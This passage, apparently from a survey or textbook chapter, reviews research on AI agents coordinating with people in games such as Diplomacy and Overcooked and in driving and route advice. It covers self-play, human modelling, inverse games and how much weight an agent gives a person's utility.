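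*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) examines three-player games in which, once one player's behaviour is fixed, the other two face a social dilemma. Both would gain from cooperating against the third, but each may be tempted to betray the other, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Such games are common when payoffs are random. Learning methods that adjust each player's strategy in small steps to increase that player's own reward fail to reach reasonable outcomes in these games.

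Self-play can still work with more than two players. It has produced very strong agents for six-player poker, where players have little opportunity to cooperate. The board game Diplomacy is a harder test of self-play.

### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by holding 18. In "no-press" Diplomacy, they cannot exchange messages. If nobody wins, a common scoring rule gives each player the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares, so the scores always add up to 100%. Players still have to cooperate. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if both players have the same attack in mind when they write their orders at the same time.

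*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human data. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn, so one neural network proposes a short list of actions for each player and another estimates the value of the positions they lead to. A no-regret method then approximates an equilibrium among the listed actions. DORA plays its part of that equilibrium, and the results are used to train both networks. The procedure also searches for unlisted actions that would do better against the current equilibrium.

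A two-player version, France against Austria, keeps the enormous number of actions but is purely competitive. DORA played 26 games against top human players and averaged 78%, after an adjustment to reduce the effect of luck.

An equal share in the seven-player game is about 14.3%. DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built from human games. A single SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six copies of DORA, so weakness alone doesn't explain DORA's low score. Two DORA agents from separate training runs were no more compatible. One scored 7.5% against six copies of the other, which scored 3.2% when the roles were reversed.

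These results most likely arise because training can reach many different equilibria, and an agent does badly among players who follow a different one. Being outnumbered does not explain them. Another agent, which started from human games and kept using a network trained on human play to propose its actions, was outnumbered six to one in two tests. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots but only 3.2% against six copies of DORA.

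*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) argues that agents trained through self-play may fail with people even with unlimited computation, because people use only a few of the many possible conventions. For example, an agent that learned to communicate from scratch would almost certainly not speak English.

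Their agent, Diplodocus, still learned by self-play but stayed close to human conventions. Let τ(a) be the probability that a model trained to imitate people gives to action a. Diplodocus penalises a strategy π for straying from τ, so that a player's objective becomes

expected reward − λ · D(π‖τ),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ. With a large λ, a player imitates people, and with λ near zero, it only pursues reward. During planning, Diplodocus assumes that players have a range of values of λ, but it chooses its own actions with a low one. It thus expects fairly human behaviour from others and looks for a strong reply to it.

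The researchers tested the agents in 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six humans, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The table gives ranks among the 43 participants who played at least five games.

| Player | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked human | 2 | 25% | 13 |
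| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 50 |

The two versions of Diplodocus used different ranges of λ in training, and BRBot learned a best response to the imitation model. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points for the agents and 6 for that human, so the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people or clearly better than BRBot. DORA's much lower score is harder to attribute to chance: its method beat top players in the two-player game but got roughly an average share in the seven-player one.

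Starting from human play and then training with ordinary self-play is not enough. An agent that did this drifted from human moves during training. In games among a varied set of agents, it scored 15%, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%.

### Overcooked

Diplomacy players have conflicting interests, so results from that game don't show whether self-play would work with people who share the agent's goal. Carroll and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. The five kitchens present different problems. In one, a narrow ring, the cooks have to agree on which direction to go around.

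One agent learned by self-play, and a second learned in a population of agents that trained with each other. To train a third, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, trained a network to imitate the players, and used that network as the agent's partner. The first two agents did very well with partners like themselves, but with a separate simulation of a human, they struggled to match even an agent that only imitated people.

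Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one of the agents. The agent trained with the imitation beat the other two in three kitchens and roughly matched the better one in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, though smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that real people learned to work around the rigid agents, which the simulated human could not do.

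The failures they describe resemble a standoff on the narrow road. In the ring, self-play agents usually expected everyone to move in one direction and kept colliding with the human until the human gave way. In another kitchen, the self-play agent used only one of two pots and waited for soup while its partner filled the other. Dafoe and colleagues report a similar problem on real roads, where self-driving cars that did well with other autonomous vehicles struggled with human drivers who inched forward at junctions.

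Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that training with an imitation of people had helped only by making the agent's experience more varied, since population training should also add variety and had not solved the problem. But they suggested that self-play might work better for an agent that had to learn many kitchens. Later research supports this suggestion. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study that found that self-play over many different kitchens can produce an agent that works well with people.

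Training in many kitchens does not fully remove the difficulty. In a simpler task, where two players earn a reward only if they go to the same one of two goals, Zhang and colleagues tested an agent trained on varied layouts. With an unfamiliar partner and new goal locations, it earned about half as much as their own agent, which had trained across many layouts with many partners of varying skill. In *Overcooked*, 73 people played with six agents in two kitchens. Zhang and colleagues' agent scored highest, although it had never trained in either kitchen, and people rated it the most adaptable. It learned without human data, so imitating people is not the only way to address the weaknesses of self-play.

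Treating *Overcooked* as fully cooperative assumes that the player only wants to maximise the score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may make tomato soup anyway. The game is then general-sum, because the player cares about the recipe as well as the points. An agent trained only with partners who maximise the score ruins this person's soup because it has no experience of partners who want something else.

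### Language models

Agents built on language models start with an advantage over DORA because they have already learned many human conventions, including English, from human text. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) evaluates 16 general-purpose language models on the full game, including negotiation, and compares some of them by having them play France in 20 games against the same set of opponents. Even models with 24 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, could play whole games and win.

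Knowing the language does not guarantee good coordination. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 studies that compare language models with people in strategic games. In one study, GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest but worse than people in the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. GPT-4 is an old model, and results vary widely between models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds the pattern in its title across providers and model generations.

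*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models play one-round games against copies of themselves without communicating. Each model was told that its counterpart was the same model. A score of 1 meant the best joint outcome (on the narrow road, this would be an orderly crossing), 0 the worst symmetric equilibrium (both drivers randomizing independently) and −1 the worst joint outcome (a crash).

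Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna reached or came close to it in four. The other 11 were smaller models with downloadable weights. Many of them did well when both players gained by making the same choice, since two copies tend to reason alike, but several scored below −0.5 when the players had to make different choices. In Chicken, the closest of these games to the narrow road, most of the smaller models scored near zero.

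The smaller models also played games between teams of two or three. With three actions to choose from, nearly all of them fell below the equilibrium benchmark in most games. Cost kept the two stronger models out of the team games, so they have succeeded only in games between two individual players. Their opponents in those games were copies of themselves, not different kinds of players such as human drivers.

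## Learning what the other person wants and how they will respond

An agent that deals with people needs to learn each person's utility and how that person behaves given that utility. A driver who waits at the narrow road may dread a crash more than most people do, or may expect the agent to go. Both explanations fit what the driver did, but they lead to different predictions. If the agent starts giving way, a driver who expected it to go will soon stop waiting, but one who dreads a crash may keep waiting.

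A human model is the agent's prediction of what a person will do in each situation. It can include an estimate of the person's utility or reflect only what people have done before.

### Asking people

The most direct way to learn someone's utility is to ask. Azaria doubts that an interface for stating a complete utility function can easily be built, and prefers survey questions or asking people why they took a particular action. An agent can also learn which actions are worth asking about. For example, a traffic app might ask only when a driver turns down a faster route, and could otherwise rely on common knowledge, such as that people driving to an airport are often in a hurry.

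The answers may still be wrong. Few drivers could say what a minute of their time is worth, and the wording of the question may affect the figure they give. Some know but would rather keep it private. People may also lie to get a better result, as Ann did about her paperclips. If a traffic app stops recommending the $10 tunnel to drivers who put a low value on their time, a driver who wants to hear about free roads has a reason to claim a minute is worth ten cents.

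### Inferring utility from choices

Inferring a person's utility from behaviour, as inverse reinforcement learning does, requires some assumption about how utility leads to action. If the agent assumed that people always choose their best action, a single slip by the person would rule out the correct utility for good. A common alternative is quantal response, in which better actions are likelier but not certain:

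P(a) = exp(k · U(a)) / Σ exp(k · U(b)),

where U(a) is the expected utility of action a, the sum is over all the actions b that the person could take, and k measures how precisely the person chooses. At k = 0 the person chooses at random, and as k grows the person approaches a perfect best response.

Suppose a human at the narrow road expects the agent to go 1 time in 10. Going is then worth 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 100 = 17, and waiting is worth 0.1 × 20 = 2. The human goes 57% of the time if k is 0.02, 82% if k is 0.1 and 99.9% if k is 0.5. The human makes a mistake less often when it would lose more by it. If the human instead expects the agent to go half the time, going is worth 45 less than waiting, and with k at 0.1 the human goes only about 1% of the time.

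With this formula, an agent can keep a probability for each type of person it might be facing and update those probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose 90% of drivers are ordinary, with the usual payoffs, and 10% are proud, with a payoff of −110 for giving way. The agent watches a driver meet another car. Both types expect that car to go 40% of the time, and k is 0.1.

| | Ordinary driver | Proud driver |
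|---|---|---|
| Utility of going | −22 | −22 |
| Utility of waiting | 8 | −44 |
| Probability of going | 4.7% | 90.0% |
| Probability of this type beforehand | 90% | 10% |
| Product of the two probabilities | 4.3% | 9.0% |
| Probability of this type after the driver goes | 32% | 68% |

The last row shows each product divided by the sum of the two. Before observing this driver, the agent would expect the driver to go 13% of the time, so going would be better for the agent (12.7 on average) than waiting (2.7). After one observation, it expects the driver to go 63% of the time, so it is now better to wait (12.5) than to go (−51).

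The update also depends on what the driver expected of the other car. If drivers expect the other car to go only 10% of the time, ordinary drivers go 82% of the time and proud ones 94%. Seeing the driver go then raises the probability that the driver is proud from 10% to 11%.

Some facts about a person's utility can't be inferred from their choices. Multiplying all the utilities by 10 and dividing k by 10 leaves every probability unchanged, so an observer can't tell a person with strong preferences from one who chooses carefully. In a game like this one, an observer also can't learn from the person's choices what they would like the agent to do. Adding 50 to both of the human's payoffs when the agent goes makes them −50 and 70. The human now wants the agent to go first, but the difference between the human's payoffs for going and waiting is the same as before, so the human behaves identically.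 To help this person, an agent has to ask, or find a situation in which the person can influence what the agent does.

Learning can also stall when an agent always waits. It will see ordinary and proud drivers go equally often, because their payoffs differ only when the agent goes. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference*, address this by adding a bonus for actions that would help tell the types apart. Their system coordinates several agents with hidden preferences, all of them language models rather than people. It stores its beliefs about each agent as probabilities, while rival systems describe theirs in the prompt and can carry an early error forward from turn to turn. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, the system came closer to the best possible result than any rival, and this held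 for all four language models tested. In open-ended dialogue, the probabilities still updated but the score did not improve.

The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a planner for self-driving cars that anticipates a human driver's best response and also acts to learn about the driver's state of mind. For instance, a car might edge towards a gap to see whether the driver behind slows down.

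### When the person is reacting to the agent

If a driver brakes to let a lorry in, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may infer that the driver likes going slowly, because it does not model how people react to one another. Inverse game methods instead infer objectives for everyone involved under which their behaviour would be an equilibrium.

Peters (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Multi-Agent Interaction*, explains why robots need to model interactions as games. Many planners first predict how other people will move, often by assuming constant speed, and then plan around the prediction. This ignores the robot's influence on those people. Other planners optimise everyone's movements together. This accounts for the influence but gives everyone a shared objective, so no driver in the model would ever block another. In a game, each driver responds to the others while pursuing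 their own objective.

Let y be the robot's noisy observations, x the true movements of all parties, and θ the unknown weights in their objectives, such as how much each driver cares about speed and about distance from other cars. The inverse game is then to

choose θ and x to maximise p(y | x), subject to x being an equilibrium of the game with objectives θ.

Checking directly for an equilibrium would be slow, so Peters instead uses conditions on the slopes of the cost functions that any equilibrium must satisfy. Because the method estimates movements and objectives together, it still works when the robot sees only part of what happened. In simulated traffic, it recovered the true objectives more reliably than earlier methods. *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games* (2026) takes a related approach, using Bayesian inference to learn the objectives during the interaction.

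The robot may have to act before it knows which objective the other party has. Peters's "contingency games" give it a plan that starts the same way for every possible objective and branches when the robot expects the other party's intentions to become clear. In simulation, this was as safe as assuming the uncertainty would never clear up, and it wasted less time.

### What driving studies have found

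Driving has produced some of the most detailed tests of these ideas, because cameras can record thousands of encounters between drivers who want different things. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, describe each driver by a single number borrowed from psychology, called social value orientation. It is an angle φ that sets how much the driver cares about their own reward r₁ and the other driver's reward r₂:

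utility = cos(φ) · r₁ + sin(φ) · r₂.

An egoistic driver has φ = 0° and cares only about r₁. A prosocial driver is near 45° and weights both rewards equally, an altruistic one is near 90°, and a competitive one is near −45°. Schwarting and colleagues report that laboratory studies classify about half of people as prosocial and about 40% as individualistic. On the narrow road, a driver at 45° doesn't mind who goes first. A driver at −45° cares only about the gap between the two payoffs, so would rather crash, which leaves the gap at 0, than give way and end up 10 behind.

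The car estimates φ as it drives. For each candidate angle, it computes the path the other driver would take in equilibrium, and gives more weight to angles whose paths are closer to the driver's actual path. Schwarting and colleagues tested the method on recordings of 92 merges on a Los Angeles motorway, comparing it with a baseline in which each driver treats the others as moving obstacles that keep to their lanes.

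| Model | Squared position error, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Other cars as moving obstacles | 1.000 |
| Game between egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Game with an angle estimated moment by moment | 0.753 |

Treating the merge as a game reduced the error by only 5%, and most of the full 25% reduction came from accounting for the drivers' regard for each other. The 25% is in squared error, which corresponds to about 13% in metres. Merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of.

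It is less certain that the angle measures a driver's character. In one merge, the second driver's estimated angle went from egoistic to prosocial as a gap opened, then back to egoistic once the other car had merged. The driver may have been briefly courteous, but because the estimate can change at every moment, it could also reflect other causes, such as slower traffic ahead. *SocialTraj* (2025), a newer prediction method, assumes that each driver's orientation stays constant during a short interaction. In a simulated merge where Schwarting and colleagues knew the true angle, the estimate was accurate only while the two cars were strongly affecting each other.

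*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the general-sum assumption more directly by modelling traffic at four junctions in Washington, D.C. Each driver in the model has their own penalties for straying from a preferred speed, accelerating hard, following too closely and coming near crossing traffic. The researchers fitted ten parameters to each of 819 vehicles, then used average parameters for similar drivers to predict the behaviour of vehicles left out of the fit.

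They also fitted two variants with the same costs. In the independent variant, each driver assumes that nobody will react to them. In the cooperative variant, every driver minimises the sum of all drivers' costs. The table gives the average position error in metres when the model is given a vehicle's route but not its final position along that route.

| Model | All 819 vehicles | 521 with another vehicle nearby | 298 with none nearby |
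|---|---|---|---|
| General-sum game | 7.45 | 7.62 | 7.16 |
| Independent drivers | 7.78 | 8.09 | 7.23 |
| Cooperative drivers | 7.77 | 8.04 | 7.31 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 8.38 | 8.55 | 8.10 |
| SUMO, a standard rule-based simulator | 11.06 | 10.68 | 11.72 |

The general-sum game is the most accurate, and its advantage over the independent and cooperative variants is greatest where drivers have someone to react to. This supports the view that drivers anticipate each other while pursuing their own aims. But the advantage is only about 4%. When the models were also given each vehicle's final position, their position errors did not differ significantly. Much of the remaining error is in timing, partly because the recordings did not include the traffic lights.

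Khakpour and colleagues could not estimate from the recordings how strongly drivers care about avoiding crossing traffic, because real drivers rarely came close enough for it to matter. Yet the strength of this preference has a large effect in an emergency. In 93 simulated encounters with much tighter timing, 43% ended in a collision at one value of the parameter for this preference and 12% at a value ten times higher. The researchers set the parameter based on safety targets instead, and a larger penalty for contact then removed the remaining collisions. An agent that learns only from ordinary traffic could also fail to learn how strong this preference is.

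### Predicting behaviour from goals

An agent can also rely on a model that imitates people without representing their utility, as one of the *Overcooked* agents did. Azaria objects that such a model can't easily generalise to people with different goals, and that it needs more data even when the goals stay the same.

Suppose the traffic app's records cover only days when the tunnel cost $10, and drivers almost always took the free road through the town centre. A fixed model has no basis for predicting what they will do if the toll drops to $5. A model based on goals could combine the same records with an estimate that drivers value a minute at about $0.50. The tunnel saves 12 minutes, worth $6, so most drivers should now take it. This prediction may be wrong if the estimate is wrong.

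Goals alone do not determine behaviour, because people depart from utility maximisation in systematic ways as well as random ones. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes several of these. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point r, and losses weigh more heavily. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, use the standard version, in which an outcome x has the value

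(x − r)^0.88 if x is at least r, and −2.25 · (r − x)^0.88 if x is below r.

People also overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. A probability p of a gain gets the weight p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61). For losses, 0.69 replaces 0.61 throughout the formula.

The effect is large if the payoffs on the narrow road are points in a game and the reference point is 0. When the agent goes 20% of the time, going and waiting are both worth 4 to someone who maximises expected points, so that person is indifferent. The prospect-theory driver gives a 20% chance of a crash a weight of about 26%, and counts losing 100 points as much as gaining several hundred. Going is therefore worth about −21 to this driver and waiting about 4. The driver will go only if the chance of meeting the agent is below about 5%. Prospect-theory values can also replace U in the quantal response formula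 to model a person who is both loss-averse and error-prone.

Waldner and colleagues paired agents that maximise reward with simulated humans that follow prospect theory. Some of the simulated humans learned by trial and error over 50,000 rounds. Others knew the payoffs from the start and chose the action that would be best for them after the agent responded.

In Chicken, when two of the well-informed humans played each other, they crashed in every round because each drove straight and expected the other to swerve. A reward-maximising player with the same belief would also drive straight, so loss aversion did not cause the crashes. The belief worked well against learning agents, which adapted by giving way.

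In simulations by Waldner and colleagues, neither the reward-maximising agents nor the simulated humans, who learned as they played, had a consistent advantage. The humans did better than the agents in some versions of Chicken but never in Battle of the Sexes. Prospect theory often had little effect on the humans' choices. It changed up to about 10% of choices in Matching Pennies, a zero-sum guessing game, and nearly half in a game chosen because prospect theory upsets its equilibrium. Waldner and colleagues do not present the simulations as predictions of how people will behave with AI, and the results give no clear reason to expect that agents will generally benefit from human loss aversion.

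### Overestimation and adaptation

An agent that optimises against a model of a person can choose badly even when the model is fairly accurate. The agent looks for the action with the highest predicted value, but a prediction can be high either because the action is good or because the model is wrong about it. The search therefore favours actions whose predicted value is too high, an effect Azaria calls overestimation.

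An agent can be too optimistic about its own plan even when its model of other people is right on average. Suppose drivers at the narrow road go 25% of the time, so waiting is worth 5 to the agent and going is worth −2.5. The agent doesn't know this, so it watches 10 meetings and uses the share of drivers who went as its model. In 24% of such samples, at most one driver in 10 goes. The agent then expects to earn at least 17 by going, but actually earns −2.5 on average. Averaged over all possible samples, it expects about 9.5 per meeting and gets about 3.2.

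More data would fix this error, but not the other problem Azaria describes, which is that people change their behaviour when the agent changes its own. If a self-driving car stops on a motorway whenever it predicts that a pedestrian is about to cross, people may learn that crossing is safe and do it more often. Mischievous children might make cars stop for fun. This could happen even if the original data perfectly recorded how pedestrians behaved around human drivers, who would not have stopped.

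Adaptation can also work in the agent's favour. People keep off railway tracks because they know trains can't stop in time, and Azaria notes that they could likewise adapt to an agent with simple, fixed behaviour. If an agent always went ahead at the narrow road, regular drivers would soon learn to wait. But the agent would hit anyone who had not learned the rule or who made a mistake, so Azaria rejects this design for cars.

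### Improving the human model

One remedy is to add noise. If the model predicts that the human will certainly wait, the agent expects 30 from going. If the human instead picks an action at random with probability ε, going is worth 30 − 65ε and waiting is worth 10ε, so the agent goes when ε is below 0.4 and waits when it is above. Quantal response has a similar effect, and it makes mistakes that lose a lot of payoff less likely than those that lose little. According to Azaria, several studies have found this approach useful. It reduces overestimation but doesn't account for adaptation.

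Iterative remodelling accounts for people adapting to the agent. The designer builds a human model, finds the best agent for it, lets that agent interact with a new group of people, retrains the model on what they do, and repeats. Each round needs new human data, and the outcome can depend on the starting point. If few people in the first group try to cross the narrow road first, the agent learns to go, the next group learns to wait, and the agent crosses first from then on. If slightly more of them try, the process can settle on the agent waiting and people crossing first. Azaria warns that both parties may also converge on selfish behaviour.

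A two-level model takes the person's utility as an input. The upper level represents the person's goals, which it has to learn from real people. The lower level turns a goal into actions and can also train in simulation, where data is easy to generate. The designer trains the lower level and the agent together, or alternately, until neither changes much. If the toll falls or a driver is late for a flight, the designer can change the utility without collecting new examples. The model's predictions still depend on getting that utility right.

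The last of these remedies is to train an ensemble of human models that differ in their data or starting weights. The agent then assumes that the person will take whichever predicted action is worst for the agent. Suppose nine of ten models predict that the human will wait and one predicts that the human will go. On average across the models, going is worth 17 to the agent and waiting is worth 2. In the worst case, going is worth −100 and waiting 0, so the agent waits. A single model that differs from the rest is enough to make the agent give way, and the agent may end up treating the human much like an adversary. Azaria suggests using the average or median prediction instead when the two parties' utilities are highly correlated.

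Most of these remedies are proposals, and Azaria reports no experiment that compares them. Azaria also suggests giving the person's utility some weight in the agent's objective. Experiments have tested this approach on people in a road game and in route advice.

### Learning by watching others cooperate

An agent might avoid modelling each person from scratch by watching how people deal with one another. In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) ask how much it would need to see. Two players play a general-sum game for T rounds, each choosing from N actions, and neither knows the other's utility. The people the agent watches have low regret whoever they play, and any two of them do about as well together as they would in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both.

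A newcomer can't rely on these properties alone, because the population may use an arbitrary convention. Its members might use their first k moves as a handshake that communicates what they want, and protect themselves against anyone who gets it wrong. There are N^(2k) possible handshakes. A newcomer who has seen M of them fails with probability

(1 − 1/N^k) · (1 − M/N^(2k)).

A ten-move handshake with two actions has about a million possibilities, and a newcomer who has seen 100,000 of them still fails about 90% of the time.

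Copying people for the whole game would take far more data, since what they do in each round may depend on all the earlier rounds. Loftin and colleagues show that an agent needs less data if it imitates and then commits. It copies a member of the population for the first few rounds, until it and its partner have established a good pattern of play. It then commits to a fixed strategy, chosen so that the partner's best reply should be worth at least as much to the partner as that pattern was. A partner with low regret will find a reply worth about that much. If the agent copies for t rounds, the number of past games it needs grows roughly with N^(2(t+1)), where N is the number of actions. With two actions, that factor is 4,096 for five rounds and about 6 × 10⁶⁰ for a hundred.

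The result requires records that include the private utilities of the people in them, which an agent watching real people would first have to infer. The guarantee also covers only what the partner could get in an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, so an agent could meet the guarantee without ever cooperating.

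## Deciding how much weight to give the other person's utility

An agent that has an estimate of a person's utility still has to decide what to do with it. Azaria proposes that the agent maximise a weighted sum of the two parties' utilities,

β · u(agent) + (1 − β) · u(human),

where β, the own-weight, lies between 0 and 1. An agent with β = 1 considers only itself, one with β = 0.5 maximises social welfare, and one with β = 0 considers only the person.

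Shapira and Azaria give weight to the person's utility because, they claim, an agent can earn more for itself by maximising something other than its own earnings. They judge the agent by its own score, so they call it selfish even when most of the weight is on the person's utility. Ethical and professional duties may also require an agent to consider the person, but the argument about earnings would apply even to an owner who recognised no such duties.

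On the narrow road, under the weighted objective, the agent crossing first is worth 20 + 10β and the human crossing first is worth 30 − 10β. If the human goes with probability h, the agent should go when h is below (20 + 10β)/150. A fully selfish agent (β = 1) therefore goes when it expects the human to go less than 20% of the time, while an agent with β = 0.13 goes only when it expects the human to go less than about 14% of the time. It isn't obvious why the second agent's greater readiness to give way should help.

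### Why it might pay

People may stop trusting or helping an agent that they see as selfish. A driver who has twice followed a traffic app into an expensive tunnel may ignore it the third time, even if its advice is good. An agent that gives up a little of its own utility each time can keep the driver listening for the occasions that matter most to the agent.

This only works if the person has a chance to respond. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with β below 0.6 prefers to cooperate whatever the person does. If the two meet only once and the person defects, the agent gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got by defecting.

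Errors in the human model are another reason to give weight to the person's utility. Azaria expects people to depart from the model's predictions mostly in directions that serve themselves, so many of these surprises will help the plan of an agent that already pursues the person's utility. Suppose a model built from encounters with pushy cars predicts that people go 17% of the time. An agent with β = 0.13 waits, and expects only 3.4 points for itself. But once people notice that this agent gives way, they will go more often, because going now earns them 30, and the agent gets 20 each time they do.

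The argument is weaker for an agent that pushes ahead. People who don't notice its habits may crash into it, but people who do notice are better off waiting, which gives the agent a payoff of 30. So when people depart from the model out of self-interest, a selfish agent can benefit too.

*Giving Advice to People in Path Selection Problems* (Azaria, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which nearly 700 people looked for the shortest path through coloured mazes, some of them with a path suggested by an agent. The agent's objective was to minimise the path's length plus a penalty for each change of colour. Some people followed the advice even though they thought it poor, and some ignored it. Others followed it but took short cuts, which could save them steps but leave the agent worse off by adding colour changes.

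### An argument from economics

Economists have a related argument that doesn't depend on errors in the model. *The Strategy of Conflict* argues that a party can gain by committing itself to behaviour that looks contrary to its interests, and a known concern for others can act as such a commitment. *What to Maximize If You Must* shows that in almost every game, for almost every way of distorting a player's payoffs, some amount of the distortion benefits the player by changing how opponents play.

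For example, suppose an agent and a person put efforts x and y into related tasks, and earn x(2 + y/2 − x) and y(2 + x/2 − y). Each party's effort makes the other's more productive. If both maximise their own payoffs, each puts in 1.33 and earns 1.778. If the agent instead has β = 0.79 and the person knows it, the agent puts in 1.43, the person raises theirs to 1.36 in response, and the agent earns 1.786. The agent gains very little, and the person gains about eight times as much.

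An agent can also profit from a distorted objective that is unfriendly to the other party. On the narrow road, a driver known to hate giving way can cross first and earn 30, while a driver known to prefer that others go first earns 20. The benefit in both examples depends on the other party knowing the distorted objective or learning it from experience.

Research on how preferences evolve gives some support to altruism. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, Bester and Güth found in 1998 that altruistic preferences can be stable in a simple model where each party's action benefits the other. But *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* proves that a group of altruists can get a lower total payoff than a selfish group, even when everyone is in the same position. This can happen only at an unstable equilibrium, which small disturbances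 would upset.

### Advice about roads

*Strategic Advice Provision in Repeated Human-Agent Interactions* (Azaria, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2012) tested whether a weighted objective helps an agent keep people's trust. Each participant chose 25 times among four roads to work. Participants earned a bonus for short travel times, while the agent aimed to save fuel. Before each choice, the agent saw the day's travel time and fuel use on every road and recommended one road. Participants saw only the recommendation, and afterwards learned how long their chosen road took. On average, the fastest road took 52 minutes and used 8 litres of fuel, while the most economical took 72 minutes and used 4.

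Their agent, SAP ("social agent for advice provision"), relies on a model of the driver in which following the advice is a fifth option beside the four roads. For each option, the model adds up the travel times that option has led to, each divided by the number of days since, and fills in a default value for days when the driver didn't choose it. Quantal response then turns these totals into probabilities. A bad recommendation on Monday therefore makes the driver less likely to follow Tuesday's, but the effect fades. This model fitted the choices of 90 people better than three alternatives.

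The researchers chose the own-weight, β, by simulating drivers under different values and keeping the one that used the least fuel, 0.58. A second version of the agent assumed that drivers usually take the option with the best record and sometimes pick at random (an "ε-greedy" rule). Its best β was 0.29. The journal version, *Strategic Advice Provision in Repeated Human-Agent Interactions* (Azaria, Gal and colleagues, 2016), adds a planner that considers only fuel but looks ahead to how its advice will affect later choices.

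| Agent | β | Fuel (litres) | Travel time (minutes) | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 6.20 | 64.0 | – |
| Always the best road for the driver | 0 | 6.44 | 56.6 | 63.6% |
| SAP with ε-greedy model | 0.29 | 5.76 | 56.6 | 70.8% |
| SAP with best-fitting model | 0.58 | 5.08 | 64.8 | 52.6% |
| Always the best road for the agent | 1 | 5.88 | 64.3 | 31.0% |
| Planner that considers only fuel | – | 5.35 | 67.1 | 52.2% |

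People followed the fully selfish advice only 31.0% of the time. Picking a road at random would have matched it 25% of the time, so most of these drivers had probably started ignoring it. The agent with β = 0.58 used 0.80 litres (about 14%) less than the selfish one.

The planner is a stronger baseline for SAP. It gives the driver's time no weight, yet it achieves about two-thirds of that saving because it predicts how drivers will react. Most of the benefit seems to come from taking people's reactions into account, and a weighted objective is one way to do so. It also takes much less computation, since SAP only has to compare four weighted sums each day, while the planner has to simulate many possible futures before it can give any advice.

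For example, SAP one day recommended a road that would use 4.19 litres and take the driver 18 minutes over one that would use 3 litres and take 43 minutes. SAP divides the agent's litres and the driver's minutes by their averages before weighting them. If the averages are those for all four roads together, 5.6 litres and 68 minutes, the recommended road has the lower weighted total, 0.55 compared with 0.58. The driver followed the advice, and did so again the next day, when SAP recommended a road that would use 1.6 litres and take 31 minutes.

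Giving weight to people's time did not necessarily help them. With β = 0.58, they spent 64.8 minutes on the road, compared with 64 minutes for people who had no advice, so only the agent benefited. With β = 0.29, both parties did better than with no advice, because the advice saved 0.44 litres and more than seven minutes, but an owner who cared only about fuel would not choose this version.

Azaria and colleagues also tested the two versions of SAP with new people and new road conditions. The more selfish version again used less fuel, but only about 5% less in one set of conditions and 3% less in the other, compared with 12% in the main test. Its users drove between two and six minutes longer. This second test had no fully selfish agent, so it doesn't show how much of SAP's main advantage remained under the new conditions. The conference paper reports 375 participants in the whole study,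 while the journal version reports 123 for the road task.

### Advice about air conditioning

The journal version adds an experiment with 272 people, who set the power of a simulated car's air conditioning from 1 to 10. A participant's score was twice their comfort minus the power used, while the agent's only goal was to save power. People could partly follow the advice. For example, someone who would have chosen 6 could respond to a recommendation of 3 by choosing 5.

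SAP again did best for itself, with average power of 3.95, compared with 4.36 with a planner, about 4.4 with an agent that always recommended the lowest setting and 5.20 with no advice. But SAP's users had the lowest scores of any group, at 11.02, compared with 12.29 for people who had no advice. Azaria and colleagues point out that an owner who values users' satisfaction can add it to the agent's utility, and that the best weight shifts towards users when the agent expects to deal with them for longer. Both remedies depend on what the owner wants, and if the weight is chosen to serve the agent, users' interests count only as far as that benefits the agent.

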